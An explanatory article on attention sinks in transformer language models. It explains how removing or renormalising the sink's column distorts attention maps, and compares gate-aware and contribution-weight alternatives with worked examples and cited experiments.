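# Removing attention-sink tokens from attention maps and redistributing their attention at inference

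## Attention weights, sinks and what it means to correct a map

A transformer is a kind of neural network used in almost all current language models and many models that process images. It takes its input as a sequence of tokens (words, fragments of words, patches of an image) and passes a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Attention moves information from one token to another and assigns a number to every pair of tokens. Researchers can plot these numbers as a grid, called an attention map, and many read it as a record of which parts of the input the model used.

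One column often dominates an attention map. It usually belongs to the first token, which may be a marker with no meaning of its own, and it can hold more than half of all the attention. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Some delete its column from the map or rescale what remains, and others move its attention to different tokens while the model runs. Judging whether any of these changes makes the map more accurate requires knowing how the model uses the attention weights.

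### One attention head

Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, set out the rest of the calculation in its standard form. The head takes the dot product of token i's query with token j's key and divides it by the square root of d, the length of those vectors. The result is a score:

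s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d

A high score means that the query and the key point in similar directions, or that they are long. In models that generate text from left to right, a mask sets the score to minus infinity for every token that comes after i. The softmax function then turns each row of scores into attention weights:

α_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)

No weight can be negative, and each row sums to 1. The head's output for token i is the weighted sum of the value vectors:

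o_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j

Another learned matrix, the output projection, maps this result back into the space of the token's main vector. Because the projection is linear, applying it to the sum gives the same result as applying it to each value vector first. For convenience, v_j here denotes the value vector after projection. The layer adds the outputs of all its heads to the token's vector, and the result is the input to the next layer.

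A small invented example shows what the attention map leaves out. The input is a beginning-of-sequence marker (BOS) followed by "The cat sat", the query comes from "sat", and the value vectors have two coordinates.

| Token | Score | exp(score) | Weight α | Value v | Contribution αv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 3.69 | 40 | 0.80 | (0.1, 0) | (0.08, 0) |
| The | 0 | 1 | 0.02 | (1, 0) | (0.02, 0) |
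| cat | 1.79 | 6 | 0.12 | (3, 1) | (0.36, 0.12) |
| sat | 1.10 | 3 | 0.06 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.12) |

The output is the sum of the last column, (0.46, 0.24). BOS receives 80 percent of the attention but contributes only a small part of the output, most of which comes from "cat", with 12 percent of the attention. An attention map shows only the weights. For this row, the sink mass σ_i, which is the total weight on sink tokens, is 0.80. The non-sink mass g_i = 1 − σ_i is 0.20 and scales how much of the other tokens' content the head writes.

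### How much attention sinks take

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention from most queries, whatever the content. The name comes from Guangxuan Xiao and co-workers. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traces the observation to 2019 papers that used the terms "null attention" and "no-op". *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, adds a second condition, that the token must carry little information. That condition is better left out of the definition, because an analyst needs to find out whether a sink contributes anything before deleting it.

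In language models the sink is usually at the first position, the only one that every query can attend to. The token there is often BOS, but it need not be. *Global Ranks Survive, Selected Heads Shift* (2026) reports a first-position sink both in Llama-3.2-1B, which has a BOS token, and in Qwen2.5, whose tokenizer adds none by default. Some models also have other sinks. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) identifies two chat-template tokens in DeepSeek-14B that behave much like BOS, though this does not happen in other models. Removing only the first column may therefore leave part of the sink mass in the map.

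Published figures on the size of sinks measure either the share of heads that have a sink or the share of attention that goes to it. The most widely used measure counts heads. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) average the weight that all queries in a head give to the first token, and count the head as a sink head if the average exceeds 0.3. On natural text of 64 tokens, 99.0 percent of heads were sink heads in Llama 3 8B, 97.5 percent in Mistral 7B, 92.5 percent in Llama 2 7B and 77.0 percent in the older GPT-2 XL. Random strings of tokens still gave 91.2 percent in Llama 3 8B, which is good evidence that the content hardly matters. A single token repeated 64 times gave zero in the Llama and Mistral models, because identical tokens in those models end up with identical internal vectors, so every position looks like the first one and the attention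 spreads out. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold has no principled basis, and the measure tends to fall as texts get longer.

Barbero and colleagues used a much stricter threshold, counting only heads that give the first token more than 0.8 of their attention. These made up 46.0 percent of heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 73.5 percent in the 70B model and 78.3 percent in the 405B model. Their introduction describes the last figure as almost 80 percent of the attention, but it is a share of heads. It does imply that the first token receives at least 0.62 of the attention, averaged over all heads (0.783 × 0.8).

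Direct measurements of attention are scarcer. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, define mean sink mass as the weight on the first token averaged over all softmax layers, heads and queries, except the first query, which can attend only to itself. Qiu and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, measured roughly the same quantity in a model they trained and found that the first token received 46.7 percent of attention on average across layers and 83 percent in layer 21. Sinks are just as large outside pure text. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, studied vision–language models, which take both an image and a question. In the seven models where every layer can attend to the whole prompt, the sink among the text tokens received 40 to 65 percent of the attention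 from the question. Many of these models also have visual sinks, which are image tokens outside the object in question that receive at least a hundred times an even share of the attention on the image. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) reports that in a robot-control model, BOS received 78.0 percent of the attention at layer 1, compared with 11.2 percent for the instruction and 1.2 percent for the image.

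The pattern is no longer universal in new models, because developers have started designing models to avoid it. When Qiu and colleagues added an output gate, a learned factor between 0 and 1 that lets a head shrink its own output, the first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7 to 4.8 percent. Su and colleagues list Qwen3-Next among the models with such gates, and GPT-OSS among those that use a learned bias to absorb the surplus attention. Kimi K3 also has gates, and only 24 of its 93 layers still use softmax attention. Rizwan and colleagues point out that the Kimi team published benchmark scores for the model but no sink measurements, so the size of its remaining sinks is unknown. Rizwan and colleagues also tested gating and did not reproduce the published drop, but their models had only about one million parameters, so the result is weak evidence about large ones.

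Sinks also differ from layer to layer. Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, count a layer as having a sink if at least half of its heads assign the first position an average attention weight above 0.3, counting only later queries. By that test, Llama and Gemma models have sinks from almost the first layer onward. In Qwen3, the sink first appeared at layer 7 for 499 of 500 prompts of 256 tokens each. In Qwen3.6, sink-like states appear and disappear as depth increases, and in some GPT-OSS layers, late queries cannot attend to the first position. In models like these, a correction that treats the first column the same way at every layer will sometimes delete a column that is not a sink.

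### Why a head would attend to a token it hardly uses

The leading explanation for attention sinks is that softmax forces each row of attention weights to sum to 1, so a head cannot attend to nothing when the context is irrelevant. It can instead put the surplus attention on a token with a small value vector, which keeps its output close to zero. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that fits this explanation. It attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to BOS, which has the smallest value vector in that head.

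Gu and colleagues tested the constraint's role by training models with sigmoid attention, which computes each weight independently, so a row need not sum to a fixed total. At one billion parameters, the share of sink heads fell from 45.1 to 2.5 percent (measured on weights rescaled afterwards for comparison), while validation loss was slightly higher, at 3.10 rather than 3.07. When they added normalisation to sigmoid attention in a smaller model, sinks returned. They claim only that the constraint is at least part of the cause. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks also serve a purpose, which is to limit how much information mixes between tokens.

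### Editing the picture and editing the model

Some corrections change only a saved copy of the attention weights, after the model has run. Dropping deletes the sink's column and leaves the other weights as they are. Renormalising divides the remaining weights in each row by their sum, so that they again add up to 1. Either edit can mislead someone reading the map, but neither affects the model or the answer it has already produced.

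Other corrections intervene while the model runs. Score masking removes a token before the softmax, so the other weights in the row grow until they sum to one. Value zeroing keeps every weight but sets one token's value vector to zero. Attention calibration is the broader term for changing attention weights during inference, without training, to alter the model's behaviour. All of these can change the output o_i. The next layer then computes its queries, keys and scores from the changed vectors, so any map taken from a later layer belongs to a different computation from the one the analyst set out to explain.

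The two kinds of edit are easy to confuse because they can produce the same weights. In the example row, renormalising turns 0.02, 0.12 and 0.06 into 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30, and masking BOS gives exactly those weights too. Editing the map on paper changes nothing else, but in the running model the new weights multiply the value vectors, and the head's output changes from (0.46, 0.24) to (1.90, 1.20). The new output is more than four times as long as the one the later layers would normally receive.

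### Three senses of "faithful"

People who call a corrected map more faithful can mean at least three things, and they often do not say which.

An edited map is faithful to the head's output if the sum of the value vectors, weighted by the edited weights, is close to o_i. In the example, dropping BOS gives (0.38, 0.24) where the true output is (0.46, 0.24), an error of about 15 percent. The error would be zero if BOS had a value vector of zero. The renormalised row is much less faithful, since it gives (1.90, 1.20).

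A map can instead be faithful to the relative weights among the remaining tokens. In the original row, "cat" has six times the weight of "The" and twice that of "sat". Dropping and renormalising both preserve these ratios exactly, so either version is enough to show which word in this row, apart from the sink, received the most attention.

A row of attention weights can match the original output without having the right ratios. The weights 0.783, 0.040, 0.114 and 0.063 give the same output as the original row to two decimal places, but they double the weight of "The". Real heads allow far more of these mismatches. The large models of Qiu and colleagues have 128 coordinates per head and contexts of 4,096 tokens, so a great many different rows would produce the same output at the end of a full context.

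In the most demanding sense, a faithful map predicts what happens when someone removes tokens from the running model. If the analyst masks "cat" in the example and leaves BOS in place, nearly all of the freed weight goes to BOS, and the output moves by 0.36. The dropped map, in which "cat" contributes (0.36, 0.12), predicts a change of 0.38, which is close. The renormalised map has the same ratios but predicts a change of 1.90, which is far too large.

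The dropped map can still fail when the removed token is the sink. Barbero and colleagues trained small language models with BOS always in first place, then removed BOS at inference. The loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56, which no one would have predicted from a map with the BOS column deleted. In models trained without a fixed BOS, leaving it out made almost no difference (2.70 against 2.69), because a sink formed on whatever token came first. The effect of removing a token therefore depends on how the model was trained as well as on the map, and the only way to find it is to run the model again.

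None of the three senses requires the corrected map to highlight where a person would look, although that is often what makes a correction seem successful. Zhang and colleagues altered the keys of visual sinks in a running model. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the image token with the most attention never fell on the object in question before the edit, but did so for 47 percent of the images afterward. Accuracy changed by at most three points across the four models that have visual sinks and whose layers attend to the whole prompt. When the team forced the freed attention onto the image instead, attention to the object rose by as much as 2.6 times, but accuracy did not change and the model's output was disturbed more than by the key edit.

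## Dropping the sink's column and rescaling the rest

People usually remove a sink from an attention map by dropping its column and renormalising the rows. *Opening the Black Box* (2023) hid BERT's special tokens and renormalised to make "subtle attention patterns" easier to see. *AttentionViz* (2023) presents a visualisation tool that lets users hide the lines running to BERT's classification and separator tokens, or to GPT-2's first token. Users can also switch off other tokens, and the tool renormalises the remaining lines.

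Rescaling is meant to make the map easier to read. A row with 0.98 on the sink and 0.012, 0.005 and 0.003 on three other tokens looks blank on an ordinary colour scale. After rescaling, a reader can see that the first of the three has more than twice the weight of the second. But the rescaled row can look identical to one from a head whose output is forty times as large.

### Renormalising a row is masking its sink

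In the "cat" example, masking BOS gave the same weights as renormalising, and the same holds for any row. Write e_j for exp(s_ij) and Z for the sum of these exponentials over the whole row. The sink's weight is then σ = e_s / Z. Masking sets the sink's score to minus infinity, which turns e_s into 0 and shrinks the denominator to Z − e_s. Every other token now has the weight

e_j / (Z − e_s) = (e_j / Z) / (1 − e_s / Z) = α_ij / (1 − σ)

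and the last expression is the renormalised weight. The argument works for any token or group of tokens, so with several sinks σ is simply their total. Porras-Valenzuela, Arora and Ribeiro (2026), in *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings*, rely on the same identity for a model in which the tokens of a graph's node may attend only to nearby nodes. Their equations apply the mask after the softmax, their code puts minus infinity inside it, and an appendix shows that the two agree once each row has its surviving mass divided out.

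A renormalised row gives exactly the weights the head would have used if the sink had been absent and all the other scores had stayed the same, although the model never carried out that computation.

The first few rows need separate treatment in models that generate text from left to right. The first token can attend only to itself, so when it is the sink, its row has σ = 1 and renormalising means dividing zero by zero. The second token can attend only to the sink and itself, so renormalising always sets its weight on itself to 1, however the model split its attention between the two. The top left corner of a renormalised map is bright for this reason alone, and averages over rows should leave those rows out.

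### The error each edit makes

Any head's output splits into the sink's part and everyone else's. Let m be the renormalised average of the non-sink values, meaning the sum of α_j v_j over all tokens except the sink, divided by 1 − σ. Then

o = σ v_s + (1 − σ) m

Dropping the column keeps (1 − σ) m and leaves out σ v_s. Renormalising gives m, which differs from the true output by

m − o = σ (m − v_s)

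Both errors contain the factor σ, so the size of the sink scales them equally, and which one is larger depends only on the sink's value vector v_s. The table gives the length of each error for a few positions of v_s, in units of σ times the length of m.

| Sink's value v_s | Error from dropping | Error from renormalising |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| m / 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| m | 1 | 0 |
| 3m | 3 | 2 |
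| as long as m, at a right angle to it | 1 | 1.41 |
| −m | 1 | 2 |

Renormalising is closer to the true output than dropping alone when v_s is nearer to m than to the origin, or equivalently when v_s · m is greater than half the squared length of m. This cannot happen if v_s is less than half as long as m. If the sink's value is near zero, dropping is almost exact and renormalising makes the output too large. If it is near m, the sink carries much the same content as the other tokens combined, and dropping it without rescaling makes the output too small.

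In the earlier example with "The cat sat", where BOS has a very short value vector, dropping gives an error of 0.08 and renormalising an error of 1.73, more than twenty times as large.

Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, derive both errors for an arbitrary set of removed tokens. The formulas are the same as for a single sink, with v_s replaced by the weighted average of the removed values. The values of two sinks can therefore cancel if they point in opposite directions, and dropping both sinks may cause less error than dropping either one. Mudarisov et al. also note that adding a fixed vector b to every value in the head adds σb to the dropping error and leaves the renormalising error unchanged. Renormalising therefore preserves a component that all the tokens' values share, including the sink's, while dropping shrinks it.

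These errors are in the output of one head with its inputs held fixed. A small error may still matter a lot if later layers are sensitive to its direction, and Mudarisov and colleagues caution that neither formula predicts the change in the model's loss.

### The gate that renormalising removes

When the sink's value is close to zero, the output is approximately (1 − σ) m. The average m depends on which of the other tokens the head attends to and in what proportions. The non-sink mass g = 1 − σ acts as a gate by scaling m. Renormalising the row preserves the proportions but removes g.

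Two invented rows make the loss plain.

| | Sink | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Non-sink mass g | Renormalised row | Output if v_s = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row A | 0.98 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.02 | (0.60, 0.25, 0.15) | 0.02 m |
| Row B | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.80 | (0.60, 0.25, 0.15) | 0.80 m |

If the value vectors are the same in both rows, row B's output is forty times as large as row A's. The two rows are identical after renormalisation, so the corrected map doesn't show which head had almost no output.

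*What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) described heads that behave like row A. It found that heads with a specific function attend to the separator token when that function is not called for, and speculated that this attention serves as a "no-op". If this is right, renormalising is most misleading on those rows, because it scales up the leftover weights of a head that is doing nothing and makes them look meaningful.

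Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, turned the idea into a derivation. They start from the assumption that the first token's value is roughly zero, rewrite each remaining weight as a renormalised weight times 1 − σ, and pull that factor out of the sum. The same factor then takes a familiar form. Let L be the logarithm of the sum of e_j over all tokens except the sink, and write a for the sink's own score. Then

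g = exp(L) / (exp(L) + exp(a)) = 1 / (1 + exp(a − L)) = sigmoid(L − a)

where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. In the "cat" example, the non-sink exponentials add up to 10, so L is 2.30. The score of BOS is 3.69, and sigmoid(2.30 − 3.69) is 0.20, the non-sink mass found earlier by subtraction. The gate is half open when L equals the sink's score, and it opens further when the query matches other tokens better.

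The gate also opens when there are more ordinary tokens. Doubling their number, with the same spread of scores, raises L by 0.69. In the example, that would raise g from 0.20 to 0.33 even though no single token matches better. Gates measured on a short prompt and on a long one are therefore not directly comparable.

For models with a learned sink, the derivation needs no approximation. The learned bias in GPT-OSS is an extra term in the softmax denominator with no value vector, so it adds nothing to the output. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026), which studies retrieval from contexts of up to a million tokens, proves that softmax with such a term equals ordinary softmax multiplied by a sigmoid gate, which leaves the ranking of the tokens unchanged. In a map from such a model, the weights on real tokens add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is one minus the gate's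 value. Plotting software that rescales every row to sum to 1 erases this shortfall, even if the user didn't intend to remove a sink.

Fu and colleagues compare the implicit gate with the explicit output gate in Qwen3-Next and conclude that all three designs resemble a mixture of experts, in which a router sets how much each sub-network contributes. In this analogy, the heads are the experts and the sink is the router.

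The gating experiments of Qiu and colleagues offer some evidence that models use sinks this way. Rizwan and colleagues point out that the gate with a separate score for each head nearly eliminated the sink, while a gate that shared one score across heads left the first token with 30.1 percent of the attention. We would expect this result if each head uses its sink to control its own output, since a shared gate cannot control each head separately. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) similarly describes output gating as a way for a head to approximate doing nothing without sending its attention to a null token.

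The weak point is the assumption that the sink's value is close to zero. Fu and colleagues tested it by setting the first token's value to zero and comparing benchmark scores. Doing this only in heads that gave the first token more than 0.75 of their attention on average left Qwen3-8B's average over nine benchmarks almost unchanged (70.38, against 70.36 before). Doing it in every head lowered the average to 64.10, and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 75.42 to 50.27. Qwen3-14B lost only about one point on average. Fu and colleagues call the overall loss negligible, which is hard to reconcile with a 25-point fall. It is safer to conclude that 1 − σ describes the gate well in heads with a strong sink and may describe it poorly elsewhere. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* similarly argues that anyone who interprets a sink as a null operation should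 also check the length of its value vector and run a causal test, because the attention map alone is not enough evidence.

### Idle heads in real models

Fu and colleagues scored each head's importance by averaging g over all tokens. They did this on 500 grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K, for models from the GPT-OSS, Llama and Qwen families. In every model, a small group of heads had high scores and many others had scores near zero. The imbalance grew with model size, and in the 2-billion-parameter models they trained, it varied little between datasets. They also cite two earlier studies in which switching off more than a quarter of the heads preserved accuracy.

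As a result, a large share of the renormalised maps a reader browses head by head will come from heads that write very little to the residual stream, yet these maps will look as active as the rest.

The average gate is still an imperfect measure of what a head contributes. The output has length g times the length of m, so a head with a small gate and long value vectors may contribute more than one with a large gate and short ones. Fu and colleagues offer some indirect support for the measure. Adding a training penalty on uneven gates raised average benchmark scores by 0.15 to 1.40 points in all nine of their comparisons, across three model sizes and three attention designs. These gains are consistent with the gate mattering, though a penalty can help training for reasons unrelated to the theory behind it.

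### What a factor of 1/(1 − σ) does to a map

Renormalising multiplies every remaining weight by 1/(1 − σ). The factor is 1.25 for row B and 50 for row A. Large factors are common. Nearly half the heads in Llama 3.1 8B give the first token more than 0.8 of their attention on average, so the factor for their rows is at least 5 on average.

Rescaling magnifies noise along with the rest of the row. Suppose a trivial change to the prompt moves 0.003 of the attention from the sink to token 3. In row B, the renormalised weight of token 3 goes from 0.150 to 0.153. In row A, it goes from 0.15 to 0.26, and token 3 overtakes token 2. Someone comparing the two maps of row A would see a marked shift in attention, although the head's output had hardly changed.

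Rounding can cause a similar problem. If an analyst saves the map as an 8-bit image, with 256 levels of brightness, the three small weights in row A become 3, 1 and 1. Renormalising those gives (0.60, 0.20, 0.20), which erases the difference between tokens 2 and 3, while row B barely changes. Rounding can also affect the gate g if it is calculated by subtracting the sink weight from 1. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that many models use, values just below 1 are about 0.004 apart, so a sink weight of 0.999 rounds to 1 and g becomes zero. Adding up the remaining weights instead avoids this, because small numbers keep their relative precision in bfloat16.

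The entropy of a row, a common measure of how widely a head spreads its attention, changes in a less obvious way. For a row with one sink, it splits into two parts:

H(row) = h(σ) + (1 − σ) H(renormalised row)

Here h(σ) is the entropy of the two-way split between the sink and everything else. With the original weights, row A has an entropy of 0.17 bits and is sharply focused, while row B has 1.80 bits and is diffuse. Renormalising raises A's entropy about eightfold and lowers B's by a quarter, so both end up at 1.35 bits. The correction may therefore considerably change a ranking of heads from sharp to diffuse, and a paper that reports entropies should state whether it used the original or renormalised rows.

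Rescaled weights are still comparable within a row, because they share one factor, but not down a column, because the factor varies between rows. In the two rows above, token 1 receives 0.60 from each query after renormalising, although the original weights were 0.012 and 0.48. The same problem affects the total attention a token receives from all queries, which some analysts use to rank the tokens in a prompt. A query that gave 98 percent of its attention to the sink counts as much towards these totals as one that gave the sink far less.

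### Averaging heads before or after

Few readers look at hundreds of heads separately, so most published maps are averages. The order of the two steps then matters. Take two heads and two ordinary tokens:

| | Sink | Token 1 | Token 2 | Renormalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.002 | (0.90, 0.10) |
| Head 2 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.72 | (0.10, 0.90) |
| Average of the original weights | 0.59 | 0.049 | 0.361 | (0.12, 0.88) |
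| Average of the renormalised rows | | | | (0.50, 0.50) |

Starting from the same numbers, an analyst who averages before renormalising concludes that the layer attends overwhelmingly to token 2, while one who renormalises first finds the two tokens tied.

The algebra shows where the difference comes from. If p_h is the renormalised row of head h and g_h its non-sink mass, averaging first gives

Σ_h g_h p_h / Σ_h g_h

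Averaging first weights each head by its gate, so head 1 gets 2.4 percent of the weight and head 2 gets the rest. Renormalising first weights both heads equally. Averaging first is better for showing what the layer passed on, though it is still an approximation because each head has its own value vectors, which may differ in length. Equal weighting is better for showing which tokens the heads attend to most when they attend to anything besides the sink. A caption that reads only "averaged, sink removed" doesn't specify which step came first.

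*Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025), which examines how vision–language models name objects that do not belong in a scene, mixes the two orders. Its attention analysis averages the heads in each layer, sets the BOS column to zero, renormalises the rows and then averages over layers. Each head is therefore weighted by its gate within a layer, but all layers count equally, even one that sends nearly all its attention to BOS.

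The study reports that correct answers go with more attention to the target object, particularly in layers 7 to 15, and infers that important semantic processing happens there. The renormalised figures show that, of the attention that did not go to BOS, a larger share went to the target when the answer was correct. They cannot show that those layers also passed on more information about the target. Each layer's non-sink attention mass would help to decide that, and computing it takes almost no extra work.

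### An experiment with and without rescaling

Mudarisov and colleagues studied how many tokens from its context a language model uses, but their experiment is also a useful test of the two error formulas in running models. At every layer, head and query, they kept the N highest attention weights and set the rest to zero. They selected each layer's weights after altering the earlier layers, and they did not retrain the models. They then looked for the smallest N that kept the average loss on text within a chosen margin of the full model's loss.

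The main version leaves the surviving weights unchanged, which amounts to dropping many columns at once. A second version renormalises them. Each version can also choose tokens by the size of their contribution (the attention weight times the length of the value vector). The comparison covers three models, with 50 documents for each, cut to 1,024 tokens.

| Model | Loss margin | Chosen by attention, dropped | Chosen by attention, renormalised | Chosen by contribution, dropped | Chosen by contribution, renormalised |
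|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5% | 33 | 15 | 31 | 24 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10% | 21 | 9 | 21 | 13 |
| Gemma-7B | 5% | 226 | 7 | 227 | 11 |
| Gemma-7B | 10% | 206 | 4 | 205 | 7 |
| Mistral-7B | 5% | 14 | 8 | 14 | 14 |
| Mistral-7B | 10% | 10 | 5 | 9 | 11 |

Gemma-7B needed 226 tokens per head without rescaling and 7 with it, but this is not strong evidence for rescaling after a sink is removed, because Mudarisov and colleagues removed tokens with small attention weights. In any head with a strong sink, choosing tokens by attention weight keeps the sink, since no other token in the row has a higher weight. The rescaling in such a head is also mild. If the sink holds 0.8 of the attention and is kept, the rescaling factor cannot exceed 1.25, whereas removing the sink would make it 5.

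The error formulas explain why the tail behaves differently. Renormalising works well when the removed values resemble the kept ones on average, and several hundred tokens from one document may well have much in common. Mudarisov and colleagues construct an extreme case in which every value vector in a head is the same, so the full output is that vector. Keeping one token and renormalising reproduces the output exactly. Keeping the original weights shrinks it, and if attention is spread evenly, the number of tokens needed grows in proportion to the length of the text. A model may therefore seem to need hundreds of tokens when fewer would be enough if their weights were rescaled to sum to one.

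Something similar could explain the Gemma figure. Restricting only the first layer of Gemma-7B to 128 tokens raised the loss by 70.9 percent, and restricting just one head in that layer raised it by 62.1 percent on a smaller sample. The later Gemma-2-9B needed only 12 tokens throughout at the 5 percent margin. The 226 figure therefore probably reflects a few unusual heads in one model rather than attention in general.

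Mistral-7B is a counterexample. With tokens ranked by contribution and a 10 percent margin, renormalising raised the number needed from 9 to 11. At the 5 percent margin, rescaling helped all three models less under this ranking than under ranking by attention. This is consistent with the formulas, in which rescaling increases the error whenever the removed average is closer to zero than to the kept one. Sinks may be part of the reason, because a sink with a very short value vector makes a small contribution despite its large weight. This ranking can therefore discard the sink, and renormalising then multiplies the other weights by the full 1/(1 − σ). Mudarisov and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it would be useful to count how often the sink is discarded.

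A smaller comparison used question answering, with one fact that the model needs and either no added background text or about 4,000 tokens of it. It measured how many tokens, chosen by attention weight, each model needed to keep the loss on the answer from rising by more than 0.10 nats (a unit of log-probability). With the original weights, Gemma-7B needed 64 tokens without the background text and 760 with it. With rescaled weights, it needed 32 in both conditions. Adding the background text raised Qwen-2.5-7B's requirement from 32 to 64 with the original weights, but it stayed at 16 with rescaled weights. Mistral-7B went from 8 to 16 with rescaled weights, while with the original weights none of the sizes tried, up to 256, was enough for the long text. The result depends on the margin. At 0.20 nats, Gemma-7B with rescaled weights needed 8 tokens without the background text and 32 with it.

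Mudarisov and colleagues could not confirm that the dropped and renormalised runs in the table used the same passages, so a difference as small as 9 against 11 may come from the texts. The drop from 226 to 7 is far too large for different passages to be a likely explanation. Each intervention also acts on the whole model, so later layers receive altered inputs, which the formulas for a single head do not cover.

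The experiment supports rescaling the remaining weights when the removed tokens have roughly the same values as the kept ones, and leaving the weights alone when the removed token's value is small. A sink with a value near zero is an example of the second case, yet the sink's column is the one analysts most often remove before rescaling the rest.

### Showing the non-sink mass

Printing g next to the renormalised map can fix this, and a narrow extra column with one shaded cell per row is enough. Rows A and B would then have the same three colours in the main grid but very different cells beside it, 0.02 and 0.80. Multiplying any renormalised weight by its row's g gives back the original weight, so one figure provides both the legible version and the dropped version. Fading each row in proportion to g is an alternative, though it brings back some of the dimness that renormalising was meant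 to remove.

For an average over heads, the corresponding figure is the average of g, ideally with its range. In the last example, the average of 0.41 describes both heads badly, because g is 0.02 for one and 0.80 for the other.

Computing the gate g does not require storing the attention weights. Fast attention software such as Flash Attention never returns the full grid of weights, but it does return the logarithm of each row's softmax denominator. Fu and colleagues show that the gate can be recovered from this number and the first token's score. When they used this method during training, it added less than 2 percent to the time.

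In DeepSeek-V4, according to Fu and colleagues, the learned sink does not absorb all the surplus and the first token can still receive a substantial amount, so σ has to include both. Where other tokens act as sinks, they suggest identifying those with both high attention and a short value vector, then subtracting all their weights from 1. A model with an explicit output gate can still have an implicit one, and the scale of the head's output then depends on the product of the two. Qwen3-Next gates each coordinate of the output separately. Fu and colleagues averaged over the coordinates to get one number per head, which is reasonable for a display but hides differences between them.

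Even a map shown with g omits σ v_s, the sink's contribution to the output. Attention weights alone cannot determine this term, because it also depends on the sink's value vector.

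## Whether the sink's column is empty

The sink's value vector can be short and still make up most of a head's output, so measuring its length isn't enough to tell whether the missing term σ v_s matters.

### Weight times length

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) proposes measuring a token's contribution to the output by α_ij ‖v_j‖, the attention weight multiplied by the norm of the value vector after projection. By this measure, a token with a large weight but a tiny value vector contributes little.

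They applied the measure to all 144 heads of BERT-base, using the 992 Wikipedia passages from *What Does BERT Look At?*. BERT's special tokens and punctuation had high attention weights, but their contributions, measured as weight times length, were generally small because the high weights fell on short vectors. For the separator token, the rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69, so heads that attended to it more tended to give it shorter vectors. The correlation was −0.34 for the classification token, −0.25 for commas and periods, and −0.06 for all other tokens. These results supported the earlier guess that attention to the separator is a "no-op" and helped explain why changing the attention on that token had hardly affected BERT's predictions.

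Like special tokens, common words in BERT's vocabulary tended to have short value vectors. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and its vector length was 0.75, but its frequency was almost unrelated to the attention it received (0.06). An attention map can therefore still overstate what common words contribute after the sink's column is removed.

Weight times length ignores direction, so two long vectors that point in opposite directions each get a high score even though they cancel in the sum.

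### Adding direction

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, add direction to the measure:

c_ij = α_ij (‖v_j‖ / ‖o_i‖) cos(o_i, v_j)

The cosine is 1 if the value vector points the same way as the output, 0 if the two are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The contribution weights in a row add up to 1, as attention weights do, but individual contribution weights can be negative or greater than 1. A negative weight means the token's value vector points partly in the opposite direction to the output.

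The vector o_i can be the output of one head or of the whole layer. With the layer's output, the weights add up to 1 over all heads and tokens together, so a head with very little output has small weights for every token. A map of these weights preserves the difference between active and idle heads, which renormalising removes.

The row for "sat" from the earlier example shows how much the measures can differ. The attention weights stay the same, but BOS now has the value vector (−0.2, −0.1), which points away from the others. The output becomes (0.22, 0.16), with a length of 0.27.

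| Token | Attention weight | Value v | Weight × length | Cosine with output | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 0.80 | (−0.2, −0.1) | 0.18 | −0.99 | −0.65 |
| The | 0.02 | (1, 0) | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.06 |
| cat | 0.12 | (3, 1) | 0.38 | 0.95 | 1.33 |
| sat | 0.06 | (0, 2) | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.26 |

BOS ranks first by attention weight and second by attention weight times value-vector length. Measured by contribution weight, it cancels about two fifths of the other tokens' combined contribution. Although BOS has by far the shortest value vector in the row, dropping its column leaves (0.38, 0.24), which is 65 percent longer than the true output.

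### Removing tokens to test the measures

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested four models, Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, to find out which measure best identifies the tokens a model depends on. They scored each token by averaging each measure over all later queries. Then, as the models ran, they removed some tokens by setting their value vectors to zero, layer by layer, so that each change affected the layers above. The texts, at most 512 tokens long, came from GSM8K and from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

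They tested each score by removing the highest-scoring tokens, which should raise the model's perplexity a lot (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text), and by removing the lowest-scoring ones, which should barely change it. Contribution weights did best in both tests and raw attention weights did worst, with a partial exception for DeepSeek-7B on web text. Multiplying by vector length helped, dividing by the length of the output helped a little more, and including direction brought the largest gain. With contribution weights, they could also remove more tokens before LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy fell on several question-answering benchmarks.

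This main test provides no evidence about sinks because it did not remove them. It kept every token whose vector had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the BOS vector, on the grounds that deleting such tokens would distort the comparison.
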